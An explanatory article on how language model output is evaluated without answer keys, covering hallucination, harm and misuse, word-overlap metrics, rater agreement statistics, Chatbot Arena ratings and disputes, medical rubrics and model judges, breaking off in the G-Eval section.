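# Evaluating Open-Ended Language Models Without Ground-Truth Labels: Hallucination, Unintended Harm and Creative Misuse

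## Why open-ended output is hard to grade

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one word or part of a word at a time. Developers test these models to compare versions and to find faults before customers do. For some of this testing, they have an answer key. A multiple-choice question has one correct letter, and code that a model writes either passes its tests or fails them. Evaluators use the term "ground truth" for a label they accept as correct. When they have one, scoring is routine, and two people who mark the same answers get the same total.

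Many requests to a language model have no answer key. Evaluators call a task open-ended generation when the output is free text and many different answers can be acceptable. Suppose a user asks for a 300-word biography of a little-known nineteenth-century botanist. The reply makes perhaps twenty claims about her birthplace, her teachers, the expeditions she joined and the species she described. The evaluator may have a reference answer, which is an answer written in advance for comparison. Here it could be an obituary printed by a learned society. The obituary confirms eight of the claims, contradicts one, and omits the other eleven because its author chose other facts. Even the contradiction is inconclusive, since obituaries contain mistakes. If the evaluator repeats the request, the second reply may differ in wording, order and choice of facts, so even a perfectly graded first reply can't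 serve as an answer key for the second.

Evaluators look for three problems in such text. One is hallucination, which means content stated as fact that is false or that the stated source does not support. Definitions vary. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) includes fluent text that lacks support from external evidence, so a claim can count even if it is true. *Measuring and Reducing LLM Hallucination without Gold-Standard Answers via Expertise-Weighting* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a factually incorrect answer that seems convincing. The term is limited here to content stated as fact because a user who asks for a short story about an invented botanist wants invention.

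Unintended harm is damage to the user or someone else that results from a model's output and that neither the developer nor the user wanted. For example, the biography might say that the botanist's living grandson committed fraud. Creative misuse is the deliberate use of a model for a harmful purpose in a way that nobody listed in advance. Someone could generate two hundred biographies of invented scientists to make up the staff of a fake research institute, and a grader who read only one of them might find nothing wrong with it.

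### Four reasons for a missing label

One reason open-ended output is hard to grade is that a prompt can have many good answers. Two accurate biographies of the same botanist may have almost no sentences in common, so a single reference answer cannot represent every good one. This makes hallucination hard to measure by comparing output with the reference, because the comparison cannot show whether a claim missing from the reference is true or invented.

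In other cases the truth exists but takes a lot of work to check. A parish register may settle the birth year, if somebody travels to read it. In *ROUGE*, a 2004 paper on scoring summaries automatically, Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of one annual summarisation contest would take over 3,000 hours of human effort. Wei and colleagues add that the people who write reference answers make errors, so an answer key may be wrong even after that work is done. This obstacle again mainly affects the grading of hallucination, but it is a practical one and would shrink if checking took less work.

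Money helps less where competent people disagree, which is the usual difficulty with unintended harm. For example, they may disagree about whether a blunt answer to a grieving user is harmful or just honest. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness". Two reviewers independently coded each of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged only 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, even though they were specialists applying a written codebook to published papers. Hiring more raters in such cases would measure the disagreement more precisely but would not produce a single right label.

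Finally, the harm may not have happened yet, or nobody may have thought of it. Bad financial advice does its damage months after the conversation, so the label comes too late for a test before release. Creative misuse is harder to grade because raters cannot label a request that nobody has thought of. A test set of dangerous requests contains only those its creators imagined, so a model could refuse all of them and still help with the sham institute, which was not in the set.

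The reasons match the problems only loosely. For example, a hallucinated drug dose is also a potential harm, and whether it hurts anyone depends on what a patient does next.

### Faithfulness and factual correctness

Part of the confusion about hallucination comes from mixing up faithfulness and factual correctness. An output is faithful if a given source or reference supports every claim in it, and factually correct if its claims are true, whatever the reference contains.

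The two come apart in both directions. If the obituary misprints the botanist's birth year and the model copies it, the biography is faithful on that point and wrong. Alansari and Luqman illustrate the opposite case with a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The model names the right author and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The reference answer has no such date, so the addition counts as a hallucination of the "extrinsic" type, even though, as they note, it may well be accurate. (Their own use of "faithfulness" is wider than the one given here. It also covers ignored instructions, such as a full paragraph where the user asked for one sentence, and answers that contradict themselves.)

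Whether an output should be judged on faithfulness to its source or on factual correctness depends on the task. A lawyer who wants a summary of a witness statement needs it to match the statement, including the witness's mistakes, while someone reading a biography needs the truth. Checking faithfulness takes only the output and the source, but checking factual correctness can require evidence beyond the source. A study that reports agreement with reference answers as "factuality" has therefore measured something narrower than factual correctness.

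### Word overlap as an early substitute

Researchers in machine translation met the problem of many good answers long before chatbots did, and their solution was to count shared words. Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002. It compares a translation with one or more human reference translations by looking at n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four words it computes a precision pₙ, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference, and combines them:

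BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

The weights wₙ are usually equal. BP is a brevity penalty, which equals 1 when the candidate is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference's length and c is the candidate's. Without it, a system could score well by producing only a few words that are likely to be in the reference. Lin designed ROUGE for summaries. Its basic version, ROUGE-N, measures recall instead of precision, as the share of the reference's n-grams that also appear in the candidate.

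Lin's own example shows how little of the meaning these counts capture. The reference, "police killed the gunman", contains three two-word sequences. The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each match only one, "the gunman", so both get a ROUGE-2 score of 1/3, although the gunman is killed in the first and the police in the second. Lin also offered a variant, ROUGE-L, based on the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order as in the reference. It gives the first candidate 0.75 and the second 0.5.

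Even in translation, where the source sentence limits what a good output can look like, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in MT Research* that a higher BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. Free text has no such limit. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) describe a speaker who suggests going to see a movie. The recorded reply turns the idea down in favour of something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. The model's reply is perfectly reasonable, but its BLEU score is 0. When they compared scores with human ratings, the best overlap measure reached a rank correlation of 0.36 on Twitter conversations. On technical support chats, the overlap measures all lay between about −0.03 and 0.12, which is indistinguishable from no relation. The ratings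 from two halves of the human panel correlated at about 0.95.

Researchers who build hallucination detectors have often used ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, to decide which answers were hallucinated, treating any answer that scored below a threshold as wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) checked this practice against three human annotators on 200 answers to factual questions, counting refusals as hallucinations. The ROUGE rule caught 95.7% of the answers that the annotators judged wrong, but only 40.1% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The sample deliberately included cases where ROUGE and a model judge (a language model prompted to grade) conflicted, so the figures are not general error rates, but they show that ROUGE tends to mark correct answers as wrong when they use unexpected words.

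Word overlap can match human judgement better than the dialogue results suggest. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' replies, and had strong language models write reference answers. With five references per prompt, BLEU picked the reply that users preferred 74.2% of the time, within a few points of purpose-built scoring models trained on human preferences. Always choosing the longer reply, however, already gives 65.1%. The quality of the references also mattered: with a single reference from a weak model, agreement fell to 60.9%. So overlap can work when somebody supplies several good answers to each prompt, but the botanist has none, and agreement with users' preferences doesn't show that a reply is true.

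### Terms for measuring a grader

Any substitute for an answer key will make mistakes, which evaluators can describe using sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that a grader labels positive; the 95.7% above is a sensitivity, with "hallucinated" as the positive label. Specificity is the share of truly negative items that it labels negative. A user can't judge how far to trust a flag from either number alone. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain a hallucination, and a grader has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It flags 45 of those 50 answers, but also 95 of the 950 sound ones, so fewer than a third of its 140 flags are right. An evaluator who took the 14% flag rate for the hallucination rate would overstate the true rate of 5% almost threefold.

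Many detectors produce a score instead of a yes or no, so their sensitivity depends on where the user sets the cut-off. AUROC measures performance without a chosen cut-off. It is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose three hallucinated answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four sound ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The hallucinated answer has the higher score in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. AUROC does not depend on how rare hallucinations are, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but can mislead a user about how many alarms will be false.

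Where the labels come from people, the first check is whether the people agree. The raw percentage flatters them when the thing they look for is rare. Imagine two raters who screen 1,000 outputs for harm. Each flags 5%, and they agree on 92% of the items:

| | Rater B flags | Rater B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Rater A clears | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

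Two raters who flagged 5% at random would both flag an item with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and both clear it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Chance alone therefore gives 90.5% agreement. Cohen's kappa subtracts it and divides by the most that the raters could have gained over chance:

κ = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.015 / 0.095 ≈ 0.16

The low kappa is fair because both raters flagged only 10 of the 90 outputs that at least one of them flagged. If each rater had flagged half of the outputs, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84, so kappas from studies with different rates of harm are not directly comparable. The value also depends on the version of kappa. Bean and colleagues used the Brennan–Prediger version, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories and would give 0.84 for the table above.

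Even when raters agree perfectly, their scores may lack construct validity, meaning that they don't measure what they are named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl and explains that a model's capability, unlike a person's height, can't be observed directly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue on these grounds that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists have long dealt with.

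One test borrowed from that tradition is to check which scores rise and fall together. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models differently, which may mean that some of them are invalid or that their designers meant different things by the same word. On BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, models' accuracy rankings matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias figure that companies publish with a new model, so buyers who read it as a bias score may be comparing models largely on reasoning ability.

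Evaluators without an answer key have several substitutes. People can rate outputs, compare them in pairs or apply a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Automatic scores and model judges are faster but introduce their own errors. With a small human-labelled sample, an evaluator can estimate how often a judge errs and correct its totals. Evaluators can also use several models' answers to the same question to help assess each answer, and Wei and colleagues built an early hallucination score on this idea. A single model's uncertainty, which shows for instance when its repeated answers to one question differ, can help identify claims it has made up. Evaluators can also check individual claims against documents and search results. For unintended harm, they can observe what happens to people who use the model. To find misuse that nobody has listed, they can pay people to search for it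 or use other models.

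## Human ratings, comparisons and rubrics

The people who judge a model's output may be anonymous website visitors, paid annotators or practising doctors. The mistakes they make depend on what they know and on whether they rate answers on a scale, choose the better of two or apply a rubric.

### Rating on a scale

In a rating study, several raters read each output, usually with the conversation that led to it, and give it a numerical score. The evaluator then averages their scores. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, ran a large study of this kind at Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Professional scriptwriters wrote everyday conversations, such as a chef guiding a beginner through a recipe. The researchers cut each conversation off at every turn and had language models write the next turn. Five annotators then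 read the conversation so far, the scriptwriter's next turn and one model's version, without knowing who had written which. They scored how similar the two versions were in content and style, and whether the model's was a reasonable reply.

The researchers changed the rating scales after two paid pilot studies. Participants found five levels confusing for style, so the researchers cut them to three. For reasonableness they settled on yes or no, because annotators who thought both replies made sense struggled to say which made more sense, and forcing them to choose would have added noise. The researchers also mixed in paraphrases of the scriptwriter's turn and randomly chosen turns. Annotators rated the paraphrases highest and the random turns lowest, which shows that they were reading the replies, but not that they could tell a good reply from a slightly better one.

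Averaging ratings can hide disagreement between raters. A reply rated 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1 has the same mean as one that all five raters scored 3. Differences in strictness can also skew the average. If a strict rater sees more of model A's replies than model B's, A's average falls even if its replies are as good as B's. Careful evaluators therefore have the same people rate every model, or subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores.

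A rating may also have little to do with whether an answer is correct. *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (2025) asked professional graders to score models' answers to patent-law questions from 1 to 10 for clarity, coherence and quality of justification. For two of the models, the scores had a slight negative correlation with correctness (−0.07 and −0.16).

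### Choosing between two answers

A rater who can't decide whether a biography of the botanist deserves a 3 or a 4 can often say which of two biographies is better. Comparison also keeps differences in raters' strictness from affecting the result, since the same rater judges both answers. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, gets replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote and doesn't check what voters know about the subject.

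Arena can't simply count wins, because a model that met weak opponents would look too good. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each model has a positive strength β, and the probability that a voter prefers model a to model b is

P(a beats b) = βₐ / (βₐ + β_b)

Leaderboards usually show strength on the logarithmic scale of chess ratings, where a rating R equals 400 × log₁₀ β plus a constant. The formula then becomes the one that Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, give for Elo ratings:

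P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − Rₐ)/400))

For a lead of 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, so the higher-rated model's probability of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%. A lead of 10 points gives it a 51.4% chance, little better than a coin toss.

A program searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, B beats C in 64 of 100, and A never meets C. The fitted ratings put A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C, which implies that A would beat C 76% of the time. That prediction would be wrong if voters preferred A to B for its jokes and B to C for its brevity, but still preferred C to A. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists transitive preferences among the rating method's assumptions. The votes must also be an unbiased sample, and a chain of comparisons must connect every model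 with every other.

### Adjusting for length and style

Voters react to a reply's form as well as its content. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, correctly predicted 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a collection of test questions with pairs of model answers, using only the answers' surface form. Chang and colleagues reached a similar 65.1% on Arena votes by always picking the longer reply. Neither figure proves that voters favor form over quality, since better answers may also tend to be longer.

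*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes how the site tries to separate a reply's style from its substance. Each vote is one row in a logistic regression, with +1 for the model on the left and −1 for the model on the right. The row also includes style features, such as length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The length feature is the difference in length between the two replies divided by their combined length. Two replies of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while replies of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. The regression estimates how much each feature helps a reply to win, apart from which model wrote it. Suppose that, between otherwise equal models, the reply that is twice as long wins 60% of the time. A model that always writes twice as much as its rivals and wins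 60% of its battles would get the same adjusted rating as they do.

Length mattered far more than formatting. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Li and colleagues point out that the method is observational. If a reply is longer because it includes reasoning that voters like, the regression wrongly attributes part of the reasoning's appeal to length. They propose randomised trials to settle the matter.

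The list of adjustments has grown since, though each one depends on somebody having noticed the bias first. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, on a competing arena, also controls for how long a reply takes to load. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site found two more biases in May 2026, when it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. Voters favoured the reply on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the earlier replies in the conversation. Arena also discards votes where the user tried to identify the model, repeated prompts beyond a limit, and votes from people whose voting pattern looks arbitrary.

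### The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh and colleagues argued in April 2025 that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. They acknowledge that several of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena. They gathered data on about 2 million battles and 243 models. Their main complaint was that a company could privately test many unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels and release only the best one, while the other scores stayed unpublished. They counted 27 such variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release and none from academic laboratories.

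Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when all the variants are equally good, because every score includes some random error. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different labels. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Arena correctly replied that the gap was statistical noise, since both scores had margins of error of around 20 points. But a company that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one, which is more likely to overstate the model's quality.

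The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported about 100 points from ten variants in a summary box, but about 50 points from twenty in the main text. Arena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. It estimated the true effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

Most of the difference comes from what each side assumed about the variants. If the variants are all equally good, only voting noise separates their scores. A score based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 such scores will be about 14 points too high on average, close to Arena's figure. This advantage fades as new votes arrive after the release. But Singh and colleagues assumed that voters really do prefer some variants to others,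 as happens when a company tests several ways of finishing a model. When they entered two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. An advantage from real differences can be larger and needn't fade. Arena considers it legitimate because testing has helped the company find its best model. Singh and colleagues see it as tuning a product to one website's visitors. That is a problem if those visitors' taste differs from what other users need, which the votes alone can't show.

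Simon Willison, a software blogger, was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the unpublished scores. He thinks hiding them encourages companies to game the ranking and deprives the public of useful information about how well each company is doing.

A second complaint was about unequal access to data. Companies whose models take part in more battles see more of the prompts that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. In their experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena answered that the experiment did not measure human votes, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as judge. Singh and colleagues note that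 ArenaHard rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, but this correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts.

They also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena had officially listed only 47 as retired. New models can no longer be compared directly with the retired ones, which weakens the chain of comparisons behind the ratings.

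Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses some of the criticism. The site now publishes a list of retired models. If a company tested a model anonymously before release, the model's score counts as preliminary until enough new votes come in. However, companies may still test several variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately, so Arena has not adopted the main recommendation, to publish every score.

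### Scoring against a rubric

A vote doesn't show why one answer was better. A rubric splits the judgement into smaller questions, such as whether the answer includes advice to see a doctor today. Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published the most widely used medical example, HealthBench, in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

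Each criterion is worth a number of points. A grader decides which criteria the answer meets, adds up the points and divides by the maximum possible. Suppose a user describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for advice to call an ambulance, 4 for asking how long the pain has lasted, 4 for explaining possible causes and 2 for plain language. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance earns 10 of 20 points. An answer that says only "call an ambulance" is far safer but scores about the same. Because points on minor criteria can make up for a dangerous omission, *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese counterpart to HealthBench, gives credit only to answers that meet a minimum of the criteria together.

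In HealthBench, the language model GPT-4.1 grades the answers. To check its grading, physicians judged a sample of answers against 34 shared criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, and that GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as often. GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 0.709. This is the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", each of which combines how often the grader is right when it uses that label with the share of cases deserving the label that it finds. OpenAI's comparison is fair, but a grader can match physicians as well as they match each other and still be unreliable if the physicians often disagree. They split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. They also marked 77% of the criteria as met, so much of their agreement would arise by chance. Treating every case as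 if two physicians had judged it gives a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of roughly 0.36.

OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, with 525 cases selected from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and models. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the benchmark's score as adjusted for length, which is sensible because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. *MDIA* (2026) found that in the 115 cases where the clinician asks a follow-up question, the benchmark's reference code passes only that last message to the model, although the rubric assumes the model has seen the earlier ones. *MDIA* also warns of a conflict of interest when a company that sells models publishes the benchmark used to grade them.

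The quality of a rubric depends on its writers. A 2026 survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, cites a study in which replacing model-written criteria with expert ones made a model judge about 27% more accurate. But even experts list only what they expect to matter. If a model's biography of the botanist includes an invented prize, and no criterion covers prizes or general accuracy, the error doesn't lower the model's score.

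### What raters miss

Arena visitors who ask about the botanist usually don't know the answer, so it is hard for them to notice a false one. Confident wording can also make a text seem more accurate than it is. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write outputs that varied in assertiveness, and found that assertiveness distorted how many factual errors annotators perceived.

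*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes similar habits. Evaluators scored answers in three rounds, with more detailed instruments in the later ones. In every round, they treated density and the number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant, and they missed factual errors. Even when they gave identical scores, they gave different reasons. This is a problem for anyone who uses agreement between raters as a check, because raters who are all impressed by the same long list of references will agree even when they are wrong.

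Experts rating answers in their own fields can catch an invented source that a layperson would take as a sign of careful work. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), researchers watched scholars test a system in their areas of expertise. The scholars planned questions of increasing difficulty, from basic facts to synthesis, and most preferred the system to admit ignorance rather than attempt an unreliable answer.

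Whether experts can still judge models' answers as the models improve depends on the task. In *EuroExec* (2026), specialists spent over 4,000 hours judging answers to 413 questions of the kind European executives face, or nearly ten hours per question. An answer passed if it met 60% of a checklist and scored at least 3 out of 5 on a rubric. Human experts passed on more than 90% of the questions, and the best models on about half. So people with enough time could still find large gaps in the work of 2026 models, although a standard that reflects how experts think may favour other experts' answers.

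By one measure, models had already caught up with doctors in medicine. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them. By April 2025, the unedited answers of GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians' answers. GPT-4.1 was also the grader, so the result needs caution. If it holds, a doctor grading these answers from memory may mark down a correct point that they would have left out themselves.

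Some evaluators give experts a model's assessment to work from. *EduPanel* (2026) presents a system that rates teaching videos and tests how well this arrangement protects against the system's mistakes. The study planted errors in some of the ratings before showing them to experts. The experts agreed less with the planted errors than with correct ratings, with an AUROC of 0.77, so they noticed many of them. Yet they changed their own scores in 21% of cases after an error and 17% after a correct rating, so spotting a mistake had little effect on whether they revised their scores.

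### When disagreement is noise

If two raters disagree, one may have misread the answer, both may lack information they need to judge it, or they may want different things from it. Hiring more raters and averaging their scores makes sense only in the first case, because careless errors tend to cancel out.

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out which kind of disagreement is most common among the HealthBench physicians. Differences in overall strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their labels, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the individual case. Neither medical specialty nor the wording of the answer helped much in predicting disagreement. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between. This pattern is partly built into the calculation, because a case can only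 have a middling pass rate if physicians split on it.

When a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous phrasing, the odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high as when there was no uncertainty. The odds did not rise when the medical question was itself unsettled. Evaluators can therefore reduce some disagreement by writing fuller cases, for example by stating the patient's age and medication, but the effect explained only about 3% of the variation. Most of the rest stays unexplained because each physician judged each case only once. Having the same physicians label the cases again a month later would help distinguish noise, where their labels change, from differences of professional opinion, where their labels stay the same.

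Arena votes have the same ambiguity. A 64% win rate could mean that 64% of visitors always prefer model A, or that every visitor prefers it 64% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model gives A the same 100-point lead in both cases. Gârbacea and colleagues looked for real differences in taste by computing separate rankings for 115 frequent voters. On average, these personal rankings correlated at only 0.04 with the overall ranking under Bradley–Terry, and at 0.43 under Elo, which updates the ratings after each vote. They concluded that the overall ranking serves most users poorly. But the voters had submitted an average of 59 different prompts each, spread over some 20 models, so each model appeared only about six times per voter. Bradley–Terry estimates can be very unstable with so few votes, and the gap between 0.04 and 0.43 from the same data suggests that much of the apparent difference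 in taste is noise.

A better test is to split each person's votes in half and check whether the two halves produce similar rankings. If they do, but the rankings differ between people, then the people disagree, and collecting more votes will not remove the difference. An evaluator should then report what share of people preferred each answer, and who they were, instead of a single average.

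## Automatic scores and model judges

Specialists spent nearly ten hours on each EuroExec question, which is too long for any developer to repeat with every new version of a model. Most evaluators therefore use programs for the bulk of the grading. Many of these programs produce "reference-free" scores, meaning that they don't need a reference answer. They still compare the output with something, such as a source document, a collection of human writing or a record of past votes, and they can't detect an error that this hidden reference doesn't reveal.

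### Scores without a judge

The simplest reference-free score measures how predictable a text is to a language model. It needs only the text and a model that reports the probability of each word given the words before it. Perplexity turns these probabilities into one number, where N is the number of words:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

If a model gives four successive words the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8, as if the model had been choosing among about three equally likely words each time. Garbled text gets a higher perplexity than fluent text. Perplexity's hidden reference is the model's training text. If that text contains nothing about the botanist, "born in 1823" and "born in 1832" will be about equally probable, so perplexity can't show which is right.

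To produce an entailment score, a model trained on human-labelled sentence pairs estimates whether a source text implies a claim, contradicts it or does neither. The claim is compared only with the source, so the score measures faithfulness to the source rather than factual correctness.

MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares a large sample of model output with a large reference sample of human writing. It uses a model to convert each text into a list of numbers that reflects its content and style, then measures how far the two sets overlap. The result describes a model's output in general, so it can't identify a single bad biography. Swapping the birth years of two botanists would hardly change it.

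A reward model gives a single answer a score r, using only the prompt and the answer. Developers train it on pairs in which people have chosen the better answer, usually with the same Bradley–Terry formula as Arena, except that e^(r_b − rₐ) replaces the power of ten. If one answer scores one point higher than another, the predicted chance that a person would prefer it is 73%. The hidden reference is the set of past choices, so if the raters liked confident, detailed answers, the reward model will give such answers higher scores. Tests for reward models have this problem too. RewardBench, a collection of such pairs, was meant to remove the effect of length by using preferred answers that were no longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues found that this only reversed the effect, because always picking the shorter answer was right on 59.7% of pairs.

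Training a reward model typically takes thousands of labels, according to Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, so many evaluators use ready-made metrics instead. Ryan and colleagues collected 48 of these metrics, only 19 of which work without a reference. For each of four tasks without references, they chose the metric that best matched human ratings on one part of the data and tested it on another. Its Kendall correlation with the ratings ranged from 0.074 for travel plans to 0.327 for the helpfulness of chatbot replies. Ignoring ties, this means that the metric and the human ratings put 54% and 66% of pairs in the same order, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. Metrics designed for one kind of text can do better on it. Zhang, Zecevic and colleagues (2025), in *ARGENT*, built a learned score for texts such as stories, which have no source to compare them with, and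 report that it agrees with human judgement more closely than existing metrics do.

### An n-gram benchmark with generated references

BLEU and ROUGE usually compare an answer with one or a few references. Imajo, Hirano and colleagues (2025) used a thousand per question in *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis*. They wrote 50 questions on the Japanese school curriculum, each answerable in about 100 characters, and had three large language models each write a million answers to every question. Hand-written rules removed wrong answers; for example, an answer about how often the hands of a clock overlap in a day had to include "22". A second filter removed any answer with a five-character sequence that no other answer shared. From the rest, they selected 1,000 answers of roughly the right length whose n-grams were representative.

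A model's benchmark score is the average of its Fluency, Truthfulness and Helpfulness scores. For Fluency, the program takes every sequence of one to ten characters in the model's answer and adds up the shares of reference answers that contain each one. Truthfulness is roughly the proportion of the answer made up of three-character sequences that occur in at least 0.5% of the references. Helpfulness measures how many required keywords appear, such as "temperature", "resistance", "zero" and "magnetic" for a question about superconductivity. All three penalise answers longer than 100 characters.

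The name "Truthfulness" is misleading because the score measures how common the answer's character sequences are. A character gets full credit if any three-character sequence containing it is common enough. If a model gets one digit wrong in the middle of a 100-character answer, the characters on either side still get full credit because they also belong to common sequences, so the score falls by only about 0.01. The keyword rules may catch the error, but only if their author expected it.

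Across 50 models, the benchmark's scores correlated at 0.9896 with grades from GPT-4o. GPT-4o was given a human-written sample answer, so the result does not show that n-gram scores agree with those of a judge that has no reference. The models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo and colleagues, 2026) later compared scores from a Khmer version with a native speaker's ratings of 240 answers. The two rankings of models correlated at 0.94, but when two answers to the same question both came from leading models, the better one scored higher about as often as it would by chance.

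Good references were also hard to produce in Khmer. After filtering, an author of the study judged only 52% of one model's sampled references to be valid, and 8% of another's. A model's own references raised its score, so the researchers excluded them when scoring that model. The method would not work at all for the botanist, because models with no information about her would generate a thousand invented biographies as the reference.

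### How a model judge works

A model judge receives the output in a prompt with grading instructions. A typical prompt, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), contains the question, the answer to be graded and a reference answer, with instructions to compare the two answers and identify any mistakes. The judge then writes an explanation and a rating from 1 to 10, with the rating in double square brackets so that a simple program can find it. For reference-free grading, the evaluator leaves out the reference answer and the instruction to compare.

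The prompt also names the criteria. A prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and leaves the judge to weigh them. A long, lively and partly false biography could score well on most of these criteria. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *HoWToBench*, a benchmark of Chinese writing tasks, that a judge that picked its own criteria and combined them in a single reply weighted them differently from run to run. Their alternative, Tree-of-Writing, uses one prompt to set the weights for a task and separate prompts to score traits such as logic and language, then calculates the total arithmetically. Its ranking of the models correlated at 0.93 with ratings from 36 expert annotators, compared with 0.88 for the best run of the judge that chose its own criteria, but it cost about eight times as much. Averaging the trait scores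 without the weights gave 0.89, so most of the small gain came from the weights.

An evaluator must also choose between grading each answer separately and comparing answers in pairs. *GreekBarBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal questions, uses grades because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. For 20 models, grading takes 20 judgements per question and comparing every pair takes 190. But a judge that gives most answers a 4 out of 5 cannot rank them.

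G-Eval, a method from 2023, gets finer scores from the same judge. It has the judge work through a series of evaluation steps, but instead of taking the grade the judge finally writes, it uses the probability of every grade the judge could have written:

score = Σ p(s) × s

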